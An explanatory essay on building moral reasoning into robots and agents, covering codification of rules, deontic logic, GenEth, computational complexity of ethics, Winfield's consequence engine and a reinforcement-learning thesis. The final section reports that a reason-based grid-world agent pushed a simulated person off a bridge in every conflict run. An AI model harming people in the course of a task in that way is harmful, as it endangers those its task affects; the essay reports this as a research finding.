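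Designers can't expect a resident with dementia to learn a vocabulary before calling for help. Speech recognition has improved greatly since 1998, and a language model could now do much of the work of translating speech into symbols, but designers would still have to make sure that those symbols had the same meanings as in the moral rules.

### Which of these costs could explain the narrow systems?

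Slow matching cannot explain why the existing systems are small, since Soar programs were running with 100,000 rules two decades before the Soar home robot appeared. Nor can slow retrieval explain why a program like MoralDM is small, since it had only a few solved dilemmas to search. Slow matching or retrieval might become important in a moral agent with a detailed memory of hundreds of people, but no system in Hajdas's sample came close to that scale.

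The difficulty of perception explains why so many of the systems stay in simulations, but not why the simulations contain so little. In a simulated home, the designer can supply accurate facts about 50 visitors and their moods without the robot having to perceive anything. Yet the Soar home robot chose among only three replies, and the ARCADIA agent had only two keys to think about, even though its grid involved no cameras.

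The labour of writing knowledge is a much better explanation for these cases. Adding one action to a care robot means writing rules for when the action is possible, what it does, and when it would be wrong. The designer must then check these rules against the existing ones, as with CareBot's moral tests. A small team therefore has a strong reason to stop after a few actions, whatever architecture it uses.

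TacAir-Soar shows that enough time and money can overcome this obstacle when experts know what the rules should be. It is less clear that they would produce a good moral agent. A programmer who is unsure how a wingman should turn can ask a pilot or consult the doctrine. No manual specifies how lonely a resident has to be before a carer should ignore a request to be left alone, and two experienced carers might disagree.

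## Can moral reasoning be stated precisely enough for a program?

To state moral reasoning precisely enough for a program, designers have to specify how it recognises the morally relevant features of a situation, which principles and exceptions connect those features to what it should do, and what happens when two principles conflict. All three are hard to specify even for a familiar rule like *keep a patient's confidence*.

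### Keeping a confidence

A moral constraint for a clinic's robot might start as *if information came from a patient in confidence, prohibit disclosing it*. This is too strict, because patients often want a doctor to write to a specialist or explain things to their family. So the designer adds an exception for consent, then others for court orders, for patients who endanger somebody, and for children, whose parents usually need to know about their treatment.

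| Exception | What a program could check | What still takes moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | A signed form | Whether the patient understood it and felt free to refuse |
| Danger to others | A threat in the patient's notes | How likely and how serious the harm must be to justify a breach |
| A child | Date of birth | Whether a 15-year-old is mature enough to keep a visit from her parents |
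| A court order | A valid order for this record | Whether to obey a court that wants patients' names in order to persecute them |

A designer could try to define "danger" as a chance of serious injury above 10 per cent. A program can apply that figure consistently, but choosing it is a moral decision, because it determines how much risk other people must bear to protect the patient's privacy. Someone also has to define "serious", including whether it covers a broken finger.

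The exceptions also affect one another. If a 15-year-old tells the robot that her father hits her, the exception for children would let the robot tell her parents. The designer then has to add another exception for cases where a parent may be harming the child.

### Can any list of exceptions be complete?

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that nobody could write a complete list of moral rules. However subtle the rules, he says, cases will turn up in which applying them mechanically seems wrong, even to the person who wrote them and has not changed their mind. He rejects a common picture of moral thinking, in which a good person knows some general principles, notices the facts and deduces what to do. A production rule works this way, with the principle in the rule and the facts in working memory.

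McDowell's main example is kindness. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but sometimes the important fact is that somebody has a right to something, even if respecting it upsets others. So someone who never noticed rights would not be reliably kind. Similarly, a nurse needs a sense of cruelty, danger and injustice to know when to keep a secret. If McDowell is right, a designer cannot finish the rule about confidentiality without also programming much of the rest of morality.

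McDowell also denies that good people always weigh reasons against each other. He says some considerations are "silenced", meaning they drop out altogether. If a newspaper offers a nurse money for a celebrity's diagnosis, a good nurse gives the money no weight. A program that adds up scores might weigh the money against confidentiality, and then a large enough offer would lead it to disclose the diagnosis. A "prohibit" preference in Soar avoids this problem, but only where the designer knew in advance what to exclude.

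McDowell gives little proof that codification must fail, and mostly appeals to what an unprejudiced reader will find plausible. He also uses an argument from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein about a person who follows the instruction "add 2" correctly up to 1,000 and then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. Nothing in the person's earlier answers ruled this out. McDowell concludes that we should not think of understanding a rule as a mental mechanism that guarantees the right behaviour. But the argument applies to arithmetic as well as ethics, and computers can add 2. We may learn something about human understanding from it, but it does not show that morality is especially hard to program.

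Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of particularism, the view that moral thought does not depend on principles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he bases this view on the claim that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or may count the opposite way. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Dancy thinks moral reasons vary too. For example, wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that is no reason to do it.

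Dancy then considers a defender of principles who keeps adding exceptions, so that a promise is a reason to act unless the act is immoral, unless somebody extracted the promise by force, and so on. He allows that this might end in a very complicated condition to which nobody can find a counterexample. But he objects that such a condition is not itself a reason. The absence of force lets the promise count as a reason, but does not itself count in favour of keeping it.

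This objection matters a great deal to a philosopher who wants to explain why an action is right, but less to a programmer, who would be satisfied with a complicated condition that always gave the right answer. It matters somewhat more to the programmer if the robot has to justify itself, since a patient who asks why it told her employer about her illness will not learn much from a list of forty conditions.

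Defenders of principles also reply that reasons may vary from case to case in a regular way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). On one reading of Kant, for example, the fact that an action would make somebody happy counts in its favour only when the happiness is consistent with the moral law. Some philosophers add that wise people could not cope with new situations as well as they do unless the reasons, and the things that cancel them, were finite in number. If so, a complete code is possible in principle, but a designer would still have to find it.

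### Which facts matter?

Even with a complete list of exceptions, a program would have to notice when one applied. Suppose a patient tells the clinic's robot that he has blacked out twice this month. His records contain 5,000 facts, including that he drives a school bus. A patient's job usually doesn't affect whether to keep a secret, but here it may be decisive.

The designer could write a rule about blackouts and driving, but would then need more rules for crane operators, lifeguards and people who look after a baby alone. Alternatively, the program could examine every pair of facts in the records, but there are about 12.5 million pairs, and it would still need a way to tell which mattered.

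Cognitive scientists call this the frame problem, or the relevance problem. In *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009), Horgan and Timmons argue that it supports the conclusions that exceptionless general principles cannot fully capture morality and that people can master morality without them.

The second conclusion is easier to accept than the first. The principle *warn people whom a patient puts in serious danger* covers the bus driver, but the program has trouble inferring that it applies to him. The same weakness could cause errors outside morality, and a program that had it might let the driver take a strong sleeping pill just before his shift. This fits the ICARUS researchers' suggestion that moral thinking is just ordinary thinking.

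In a small simulated world, the designer solves the frame problem by hand. The designer includes only the facts that matter and, as with ARCADIA's yellow key, hard-codes the check for a conflict. A program's success in such a world is therefore poor evidence of how well it would do in a hospital.

### Weighing one duty against another

The British philosopher W. D. Ross offered a middle way between strict rules and no rules, based on prima facie duties. A prima facie duty always counts for or against an action, but a more important duty can override it. His *What Makes Right Actions Right* traces these duties to relations between people, such as those between friends, between debtor and creditor, or between someone who makes a promise and the person who receives it. When duties conflict, Ross thinks people can only study the situation until they form a "considered opinion (it is never more)"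 that one duty matters most.

Michigan Tech's *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory* notes that Ross accepted rules of thumb, such as that avoiding harm generally comes before doing good, but no ranking of duties that holds in every situation. A designer can therefore take a list of duties from Ross, but not a procedure for deciding between them.

A fixed ranking of moral principles is easy to program but gives terrible results. A robot that always puts confidentiality first would stay silent about a planned murder, and one that always puts preventing harm first would reveal a person's diagnosis to keep someone else from catching a cold.

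Weighting the duties seems more promising. The designer could score each option on both duties, with a positive number for fulfilling a duty and a negative number for violating it. In one invented case, a patient has a cold and the receptionist wants to know so she can keep away. In the other, the robot could prevent a violent attack by revealing a patient's psychiatric history.

| Case | Option | Confidentiality | Preventing harm |
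|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Tell the receptionist | −1 | +1 |
| Cold | Stay silent | +1 | −1 |
| Attack | Warn the victim | −2 | +2 |
| Attack | Stay silent | +2 | −2 |

Most people would keep quiet about the cold but warn the victim of the attack. A program that compares weighted totals, as Moral Coppélia does, can't give both answers with one pair of weights, because it would have to weight confidentiality above preventing harm in the first case and below it in the second.

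The designer could avoid this by scoring the attack as −10 instead of −2. That may well be reasonable, but the designer would have decided the case first and then chosen a number to fit it. Moral Coppélia's extra points for full respect for autonomy served the same purpose.

In *Limitations of Computational Morality*, Richter (2026) objects more generally that rule-based systems need someone to decide beforehand which principle takes priority. One system Richter discusses uses a logic in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, so the program can change its recommendation when it learns of a duty. But its designers had already decided that duties override good consequences, and nobody can argue with the program about whether duties should. For Richter, ethics belongs to social practices in which people ask for reasons and challenge them.

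This fairly describes what such programs lack, but it is weaker as an objection to using them, because hospitals also fix some priorities in advance, partly so that patients know what to expect. Richter grants that rule-based designs have an advantage here, since they apply the same principle in different cases.

### Duties that arise after a wrong

Some duties exist only because somebody has already failed in another one. If a clinic sends a patient's records to the wrong address, it ought to tell the patient. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that duties of this kind cause trouble in deontic logic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains the problem with a broken promise, and a breach of confidence works the same way. Let *k* mean that the clinic keeps the confidence and *r* that it reports a breach to the patient. As before, O means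 "it is obligatory that", while ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then":

1. The clinic ought to keep the confidence: O(k)
2. It ought to be that if the clinic keeps the confidence, it does not report a breach: O(k → ¬r)
3. If the clinic does not keep the confidence, it ought to report a breach: ¬k → O(r)
4. The clinic does not keep the confidence: ¬k

In ordinary English, all four statements can be true together. In standard deontic logic, 1 and 2 imply O(¬r), meaning the clinic ought not to report a breach. But 3 and 4 imply O(r), meaning it ought to report one. An axiom of the logic rules out contrary obligations, so the four statements together are contradictory.

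Dropping the axiom makes things worse, because in logics of this family a single pair of contrary obligations then implies that everything is obligatory. The care robot that Scheutz and Malle describe has a duty to give medication and a duty not to, so it would have the same problem if it reasoned in such a logic.

Another repair rewrites statement 3 as O(¬k → r). This removes the contradiction, but the new version follows from statement 1. So does any other statement of the same form, such as "the clinic ought to sell the records if it fails to keep them confidential."

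Logicians have found better repairs. Carmo and Jones use separate symbols for ideal and actual obligations. Ideally, the clinic keeps the records confidential and has nothing to report, but as things stand, it ought to report the breach. According to the encyclopedia, this leaves it unclear which kind of obligation should guide action. Other logicians add time to the logic, so that the duty of confidentiality holds until the records go out and the duty to report holds afterwards.

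Chisholm's paradox is a good reason to avoid building a robot on standard deontic logic, but not to doubt that morality can be stated precisely, since the four English sentences are clear enough. A Soar programmer could write *if a breach has occurred, tell the patient*, and the rule would fire at the right time without deriving anything from the duty the clinic had broken.

### Learning a principle from experts

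Designers can ask experts to judge particular cases and have a program find a principle that fits their judgments, instead of writing one themselves. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that does this. The Andersons start from Ross's idea of duties that can override one another.

GenEth represents an action as a list of whole numbers, one for each duty, like the scores in the table above. It represents a case as the better action's scores minus the worse action's. If ethicists prefer silence about the cold, that case becomes (2, −2), because silence scores two points higher on confidentiality and two points lower on preventing harm. If they prefer a warning about the attack, that case becomes (−4, 4).

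The program then looks for a principle:

1. It begins with a principle so loose that it prefers every action to every other.
2. It raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the principle no longer endorses the choices that the ethicists rejected.
3. If this also excludes a choice that they approved, it adds another clause to cover that choice.

For the cold and the attack, one principle that works is to prefer an action if it meets either of these conditions:

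- it is at least three points better at preventing harm; or
- it is no more than one point worse for confidentiality and no more than three points worse at preventing harm.

This gives both answers, which no pair of weights could do. Anderson and Anderson chose the method partly because they had already proved that simple weights cannot capture how duties interact.

GenEth also reports a contradiction when two cases have the same numbers but the ethicists judge them differently. The ethicists must then correct a judgment, name another relevant feature or use a finer scale. This helps them recognise what matters, although the program cannot identify which feature they overlooked.

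Anderson and Anderson used GenEth to find principles for reminding patients to take medication, responding to patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They then asked five ethicists 28 questions each. Of the 140 answers, 123 (88 per cent) matched the program's, and most of the ethicists agreed with the program on every question. They disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who refuses treatment.

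The result is less impressive than it looks because sixty per cent of the questions came from the cases used to train the program, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, the agreement was 95 out of 112, or 85 per cent. This is decent evidence that ethicists agree about simple cases in narrow areas, but weaker evidence that the principles work on new cases.

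The driving principle that GenEth learned from six cases has an obvious gap. One clause favors the action that better keeps the car in its lane, and another favors the action that better prevents a collision. If a driver swerves to avoid a child and the car could take control to stay in its lane, the principle would rank taking control above letting the driver swerve, and also the reverse. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that the principle does not cover everything an assisted-driving system would have to do, and they expect further cases to refine it.

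People also have to supply the numbers. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons describe how they put a principle for medication reminders into Nao, a small humanoid robot. A doctor first enters when the patient should take the medicine, how much harm missing it could cause, how much good taking it could do, and how long it would take for the harm to occur and for the benefit to disappear. The robot uses these figures to decide when a reminder is worth the intrusion and when to notify the doctor. It resolves the conflict between duties itself, but relies on the doctor's estimates of harm and benefit.

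The same would be true of the clinic's robot. GenEth could learn how much weight to give a patient's consent, but somebody would have to look at a frightened patient with her son standing beside her and enter a number for how freely she agreed.

The Andersons have a strong reply to McDowell and Dancy. They need a code only for the jobs a particular machine does, not for the whole of life, and many professions already have written codes. They also think machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. A medication robot can work well under those limits even if no code could capture what a wise nurse knows.

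### Would a better code give a robot more options?

Designers can give a system more actions to choose from without a complete moral code, so even if morality resists codification, that may not be why so many systems choose between only two or three. The Andersons trained GenEth on dilemmas with two actions each, but a principle that compares two actions can also sort a longer list, one pair at a time. In *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz describe a care robot with six actions: recharging, reminding, engaging with a patient, warning, notifying somebody and looking for a task. These make only 15 pairs, and the robot compares the actions on seven duties, using ten facts about the situation, such as whether the battery is low or the patient has refused medication.

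A robot can also have many options and a poor moral code. Van Dang and colleagues could have given their Soar home robot a dozen more replies and scored them all with Asimov's laws, though it would have made more mistakes. The difficulty of codifying morality therefore explains why careful designers hold back, as the LIDA care robot's designers did when they settled for simple constraints, but not why anyone would be unable to go further. It also hardly applies to a task with two coloured keys.

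The moral work grows when designers add new kinds of action. If the designers of the six-action robot let it telephone a patient's relatives, they would have to add a duty concerning confidentiality, because none of its seven duties covers that. They would then have to score every action on the new duty and ask ethicists about new cases, including one in which the patient is afraid of the relative. Adding a second way to recharge the battery would require almost none of this work.

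## Would a precisely stated morality be too costly to compute?

Even with a fast architecture and a complete moral code that gives every outcome a numerical value, a program might take too long to work out what the moral code requires. The delay would come from the moral problem itself, so neither faster rule matching nor clearer principles would remove it.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the problem's size n, such as n or n². They count steps because a faster computer shortens each step but doesn't reduce the number of steps. If a problem takes 2^n steps, a computer that performs a billion steps a second needs 13 days when n is 50 and about 37 years when n is 60.

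### Choosing one action and choosing a plan

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) starts with an agent that can find the moral value of any outcome in a single step. To find the best of n actions, the agent looks at each one once, which takes 3 + 5n steps in a simple program, or 5,003 steps for a thousand actions. The problem stays tractable if each outcome has several values, such as pleasure, fairness and trust, as long as the program can add them up.

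The difficulty starts when the agent can do several things and their effects depend on one another. A painkiller and a sleeping pill might each help a patient but harm her if she takes both. The agent then has to evaluate combinations of actions, and n actions have 2^n combinations, including doing nothing. If order matters too, there are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 ways to order all n actions.

For a robot with a list of care tasks, the numbers are:

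| Tasks | Possible sets of tasks | Possible orders for all the tasks | Time to check every order at a million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 24 | 24 millionths of a second |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3,628,800 | 3.6 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2.4 × 10^18 | about 77,000 years |

These figures apply when any set or order could have any value, so the robot cannot rule one out without checking it. Real tasks usually have more structure. If the 20 tasks do not affect one another, the robot can decide on each separately, which takes 20 checks.

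Ordering tasks can also become much easier if each task takes a fixed time and the harm from delaying it depends only on when the robot finishes it. The robot then needs to keep track of which tasks it has done, but not their order. Dynamic programming, which solves small parts of a problem and reuses the answers, finds the best order of 20 tasks in about 10.5 million steps. At a million steps a second, that takes about ten seconds instead of 77,000 years. The number of steps still grows exponentially, so 40 tasks would take more than eight months.

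### Predicting what will happen

A real agent also has to predict the outcomes. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of how events affect each other's probability. Stenseke draws one for a trolley problem with eight yes-or-no variables, including whether it is a public holiday, whether the train operators are stressed and whether somebody pulls the lever. A program can use the known facts to calculate the probability that the trolley will hit five people.

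If each event depends only on the one before it, the work grows in proportion to the number of events. For networks in general, calculating an exact probability is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for such problems, though nobody has proved it. Approximating the probability to a guaranteed accuracy is also NP-hard.

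Predictions become harder still when the situation changes while the agent is busy. Stenseke's example is a kindergarten with fewer babysitters than children, where any unwatched child may get into mischief. A robot caring for several patients has a similar problem, since one patient may deteriorate while the robot feeds another. Under standard assumptions, even approximating the best way to divide attention is intractable in the general form of this problem. For some problems of planning indefinitely far ahead with incomplete information, no program can find the best plan in every case, however long it runs.

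### Are moral rules cheaper?

If a robot has a stored rule for every situation, it can look up the right action in one step. But somebody has to work out the rules beforehand, and the robot has to recognise which situation it is in.

Rules that refer to other people take more computation. Stenseke considers two versions of the Golden Rule, the principle of treating others as one would like to be treated. In the first, a robot checks its possible actions against its own preferences, so 10 actions and 20 preferences give 200 combinations. In the second, it checks the same actions against the preferences of other people, so 50 residents with 20 preferences each give 10,000. Both versions are tractable, but the second requires the robot to know what all 50 people want.

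A more ambitious rule would tell everyone to follow the plan that would be best if they all followed it. In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody has a reason to change only their own. Finding the equilibrium with the greatest total benefit is NP-hard, so even a rule this short can take a great deal of computation to apply.

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, compare principles by applying them to whole plans. They do this because a step that makes things worse for a while, such as a painful injection, may be necessary for a better result. They give actions and facts numbers, with negative numbers for bad ones, and define several tests for a plan:

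- **Deontology:** no action in the plan has a negative number.
- **Do no harm:** any harm present at the end would still be there if the agent had left out any selection of the plan's actions.
- **Utilitarianism:** the agent could not have reached a final state with a higher total.
- **Asimov's first law:** no other plan would have avoided any of the harms present at the end.

In their version of the trolley problem with a switch, each survivor counts as 1 and each death as −1. Pulling the lever gives 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing gives 1 − 5 = −4, so the utilitarian test permits only pulling. The deontological test also permits it, because pulling a lever is not bad in itself. The do-no-harm test forbids it, because the one man would otherwise have lived. Asimov's law permits neither choice, because each results in a death that the other would have prevented.

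The tests also differ in how much computation they need. For a plan with 20 actions, the deontological test looks up 20 numbers. The do-no-harm test may have to replay the plan with every possible combination of actions left out, which is about a million versions. The utilitarian test may have to consider every state the robot could have reached, and 30 yes-or-no facts can describe about a billion states. Stenseke reports that Lindner and his co-authors proved that the deontological test takes time proportional to the length of the input, while the utilitarian and harm-avoidance tests are intractable in general, again on standard assumptions.

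The deontological test is quick partly because someone has already judged every action and recorded the verdict as a number. According to Stenseke and Balkenius in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, C. J. Reynolds concluded in 2005 that both consequentialism and deontology take exponential time in the worst case. They say this conflicts with the result for plans. The two analyses may simply cover different tasks for a deontological agent, because deriving a verdict from a general principle can take far longer than looking one up.

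### The cost of learning

A robot could instead learn what to do from examples and skip most of the calculation when it acts. In one standard model of learning, the number of examples that is enough is:

examples = (1 / ε) × ln(number of candidate rules / δ)

Here ε is the error rate the designer will accept, δ is the acceptable chance of getting a worse rule, and ln is the natural logarithm. With a million candidate rules, an error rate of 5 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of a worse rule, about 370 examples are enough. With a billion candidates, the number rises only to about 510.

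The formula assumes that one of the candidate rules is correct and that later cases resemble the training cases. It also gives only the number of examples needed. Finding a rule that fits them can still be NP-hard, even for some simple kinds of rule. Stenseke thinks the bigger problem is justifying the moral assumptions that designers must build in for learning to work. In a care home, for example, somebody would have to choose which features of each case the robot could use.

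### Moral breadth and moral depth

If an agent cannot calculate everything, it has to decide what to leave out. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, describe this choice with two dimensions. Moral breadth is how many people, groups and relationships the agent represents separately. Moral depth is how many steps ahead it follows the consequences. In their simplified model, with breadth b and depth H:

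cost = αb + βbH^p

The constants α and β set how much computation it takes to represent the situation and to predict what happens, and p is at least 1. If an agent has a fixed amount of computation, increasing breadth leaves less for depth. If p is 1 and prediction uses nearly all the computation, considering twice as many people halves how far ahead the agent can look.

Their example concerns an online network with two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links the groups. A moderator can sanction only the extremists or sanction the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation at first but cause lasting resentment. Scores closer to zero are better:

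| Steps ahead | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator that looks two steps ahead sanctions all three and makes the worse choice in the long run. Too little breadth can lead to the same mistake. If the moderator saves effort by treating the extremists and the connector as one group, it can no longer sanction the extremists alone. Limited computing power could therefore reduce the number of options as well as lead to bad choices among them.

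Kanwal and colleagues also interpret ethical theories as ways to allocate limited computation. A utilitarian considers many people, while a contractualist considers a few in depth, asking whether anyone affected could reasonably object. A deontologist saves effort by ruling out some plans from the start, and a virtue ethicist relies on habits learned earlier. Kanwal and colleagues call these descriptions caricatures. For example, a utilitarian with one patient might well look further ahead than a contractualist.

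The framework explains why agents have to compromise, but gives little idea of when a care robot would have to. The simplified formula leaves out the search through possible sequences of actions, which is where Stenseke's 2^n and n! come from. The online network has five people and six relationships, so its breadth is 11. Looking ten steps ahead takes roughly 110 small calculations for each option, which any modern computer could do without merging people into groups.

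### Does an agent need the best answer?

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. Miles Brundage had reached a similar conclusion less formally in *Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2014). The conclusion is reasonable if a perfect machine has to find the best action in every possible situation. A care robot can be useful without coming close to that standard.

Intractability results describe how the work grows in the worst case, and ordinary cases may be much easier. Suppose only three of a robot's 20 tasks affect one another. To decide which tasks to do, the robot can compare the eight possible combinations of those three and judge the other 17 separately, which takes 25 checks in all. Stenseke accepts that many NP-hard problems are manageable when the difficult part is small. But the difficult cases may come in emergencies, such as a fire or an outbreak of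 infection, when many patients need help at once and each decision affects the others.

People also cope without checking 10^18 possibilities. A nurse with 20 tasks might start with the most urgent, and a robot could sort the tasks by urgency with at most 190 comparisons. This rule could fail if, for example, a patient had to take a less urgent medicine before a meal, but a designer could add that requirement. Stenseke draws on such limits to propose a "Moral Tractability Thesis", which holds that human moral thinking must be tractable. The thesis also implies that a moral theory meant to guide action should not require calculations the agent cannot perform.

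People who rely on shortcuts can miss better options without knowing it, because they don't look for them. Stenseke calls trust in inherited rules "optimistic conservatism", since it assumes that the rules exist for good reasons.

Stenseke and Balkenius compared shortcuts with a full search in a simulation of ten situations, where each action had a value between −40 and 40, initially unknown to the agent. One program tried every action and then, whenever a situation came up again, compared all the results to find the best. A second repeated the first action it found with a positive value, which was much faster but often led to choices that were only satisfactory. A third tried everything once and stored the best action for each situation as a rule. It eventually made the same choices as the first program with a twentieth of the computation.

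The third program shows that rules can save effort without making decisions worse, at least when the same situations recur. But it found its rules by trying every action, including the most harmful ones, which a care robot could not do with real patients.

Stenseke analyses exact solutions instead of approximate ones for two reasons. A strict reading of the theories requires them, and anyone who accepts an approximation has to say how far from the best is acceptable. If the best plan is worth 100, the best available approximation might be worth only 50. This is a fair point, but approximation can still be acceptable. Designers already make such moral decisions when they choose weights and thresholds, and many moral theories require an agent only to avoid what is impermissible. A more serious problem is that some tasks, such as dividing attention among the children in the kindergarten, are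 hard even to approximate.

### Could cost have kept the systems to four options?

Most of the agents in Hajdas's review choose one action at a time, and the work of comparing actions grows only in proportion to the number of actions. If the Soar home robot had 300 replies with known values instead of three, choosing among them would take 1,503 steps by Stenseke's count, which is trivial for any computer.

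Planning would not have been a problem at this size either. A robot that can use any or all of four actions has 15 combinations to choose from, or 64 possible plans if order matters. At a million plans a second, checking all 64 takes 64 millionths of a second. The computational demands in Stenseke's analysis therefore cannot explain why designers stopped at two to four options.

Comparing even two options can take a long time if the program has to predict how each would affect hundreds of people. CareBot's designers worried about this, which may have put them off attempting a richer moral theory. But CareBot and the Soar robot use simple rules or ready-made scores, and applying these to a longer list of actions would have taken very little extra computation.

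The amount of computation needed would become an obstacle for a robot that had to plan 20 or more interacting tasks for a whole ward while its patients' conditions changed, but none of the nine systems attempts anything like that.

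## Do moral agents built without a cognitive architecture have the same limits?

Moral agents built without a cognitive architecture can serve as a comparison group. If they are much broader than the systems in Hajdas's review, cognitive architectures are probably limiting those systems. If they are just as narrow, the architecture is unlikely to be the main cause.

One weakness of this comparison is that both groups tend to have small budgets and short projects, and to test on dilemmas. If a lack of money keeps every project small, none of them gets far enough to find out whether an architecture would become an obstacle later. The two groups could also be narrow for different reasons, for example because rules take a long time to write in one and training takes a long time in the other. Finding that both are equally narrow would therefore help explain why existing systems are small, but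 it wouldn't show how large a system an architecture could support.

### Robots that simulate an action before taking it

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe a small wheeled robot called A, after Asimov. It drives towards a goal in an arena measuring 220 by 180 centimetres, which contains a square "hole" that exists only in software. A second robot, H, stands in for a human. H can avoid obstacles but cannot detect the hole. Every half second, A runs a program called a consequence engine:

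1. It lists about 30 points to which A could move.
2. It simulates the next ten seconds for each point, including what H would do.
3. It scores the danger to each robot.
4. If H would be equally safe whatever A did, A picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action that is least dangerous for H.

In a simplified example, danger runs from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), and a human is about to walk into the hole. If the robot stands still, the danger is 0 for the robot and 10 for the human. If it bumps into the human, the danger is 4 for both, so it bumps into the human.

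The full program also has to balance danger against progress towards the goal. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a weighted sum of danger, progress and how close A would come to the other robots. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), researchers who verified the system converted this scoring into logical comparisons of how serious an outcome was and whether a human or a robot suffered it. The designers of the Soar home robot faced the same choice between adding up scores and putting some harms strictly first.

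On its own, A always avoided the hole. When H headed for the hole, A drove into its path and made it turn away in every run. In a third experiment, two robots moved towards the hole from equal distances. A saved at least one of them in about 58 per cent of 33 runs and both in 9 per cent, so it saved neither in about 14 runs. The engine chooses again every half second and keeps no record of its last choice. When the robots were in equal danger, A tried to rescue both at once and arrived too late for either. It succeeded mainly when small differences in timing or position led it to detect one robot's danger first.

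Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between the two, but thought it needed an ethical basis rather than an engineering one. That seems too cautious here, because almost any moral theory would prefer saving either robot to saving neither. A could have tossed a coin and stuck to the result, so it needed the commitment that Bello and Bridewell emphasise more than it needed a moral principle.

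Computing power limited A's options. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could run 30 ten-second simulations every half second. Winfield and colleagues therefore placed the points in a one-square-metre area around the hole and the goal. Covering the whole arena at the same spacing would take about 120 points, which a computer four times as fast could handle, but the extra points would only give A more places to drive to. A also relied on an external tracking system to locate the other robots. Its model of the arena was programmed in advance, so it could not have responded if someone had rearranged the arena.

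Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, used two humanoid NAO robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. It contained two small tables, one of which the experimenters designated as dangerous. The ethical robot considered at most five destinations: the two tables and three points along the other robot's predicted path. It rated each robot's safety by its predicted final distance *d*, in metres, from the dangerous table:

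safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

The ethical robot considered only the "human" robot's safety if that safety would be 0.75 or less, which means the "human" robot would end up within about 36 centimetres of the dangerous table. Otherwise, the ethical robot considered its own safety and any order it had received.

Four experiments tested whether the robot followed Asimov's laws. It avoided the dangerous table when it had no orders, but went there when told to. It blocked the other robot's path to danger, even when this meant delaying an order to go elsewhere. These results show that the program applied its priorities in the right order, but each experiment used the same two tables and the same few destinations.

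Vanderelst and Winfield defend the short list of options with psychological research. A model of human decision-making fitted the data best when it assumed that people evaluate at most two or three strategies. This supports having a short list, but not one that never changes, because people consider different strategies in different situations. A carer thinks of different actions when a patient is choking than when a patient is lonely, whereas the robot always gets its options from the same calculation of positions.

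This robot fits the comparison group imperfectly because its design follows a theory that thinking reuses the processes of perceiving and acting, and Hajdas accepted new frameworks that imitate human cognition. The wheeled robot is a clearer case.

The consequence engine did not grow much over the years. Winfield and Blackmore (2021), in *Experiments in Artificial Culture*, still describe it as typically testing 30 actions every half second, looking ten seconds ahead. By then, researchers had used it to make robots safer, to let them imitate each other's goals, and to help two robots pass each other as pedestrians do. But they had not used it to build a robot with a much wider range of moral choices.

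### An agent that learns which reasons matter more

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) points out that the moral behaviour of agents trained this way does not carry over to new environments, and that these agents can justify a decision only by reporting that it maximised the reward.

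*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz 2025), a master's thesis at Saarland University, describes an agent designed to do better on both. The agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge in a seven-by-seven grid. At each step it can move in one of four directions, stay where it is, or pull somebody out of the water. One person crosses the bridge while another walks along the shore and may fall in. The agent is obliged to rescue people from the water and not to push anyone off the bridge.

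It learns these obligations from a "moral judge", which comments on particular cases. Suppose the agent stays off the bridge because someone is crossing, while another person is drowning on the far side. The judge replies that the agent should have followed the obligation *rescue* because *a person is in the water*. The agent adds the rule "if a person is in the water, rescue them", unless it already has it. It then ranks this rule above the one it just followed, and applies the new ranking whenever the two conflict.

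Neural networks turn the obligations into movements. One network learns how to reach people in the water, another blocks steps that would push somebody off the bridge, and a third learns to deliver the package. The rules and their ranking stay separate from the networks, so a person can see which reason the agent acted on.

Dargasz tested the agent in 1,000 runs. It delivered every package, and it completed a rescue in all 631 runs in which someone ended up in the water. But in all 44 runs in which its obligations conflicted, it pushed a person off the bridge. A rival agent, which learned only from rewards for delivering packages, rescuing people and not pushing them, also rescued everyone but pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It had also learned where the person on the shore would fall in, and went there to wait.

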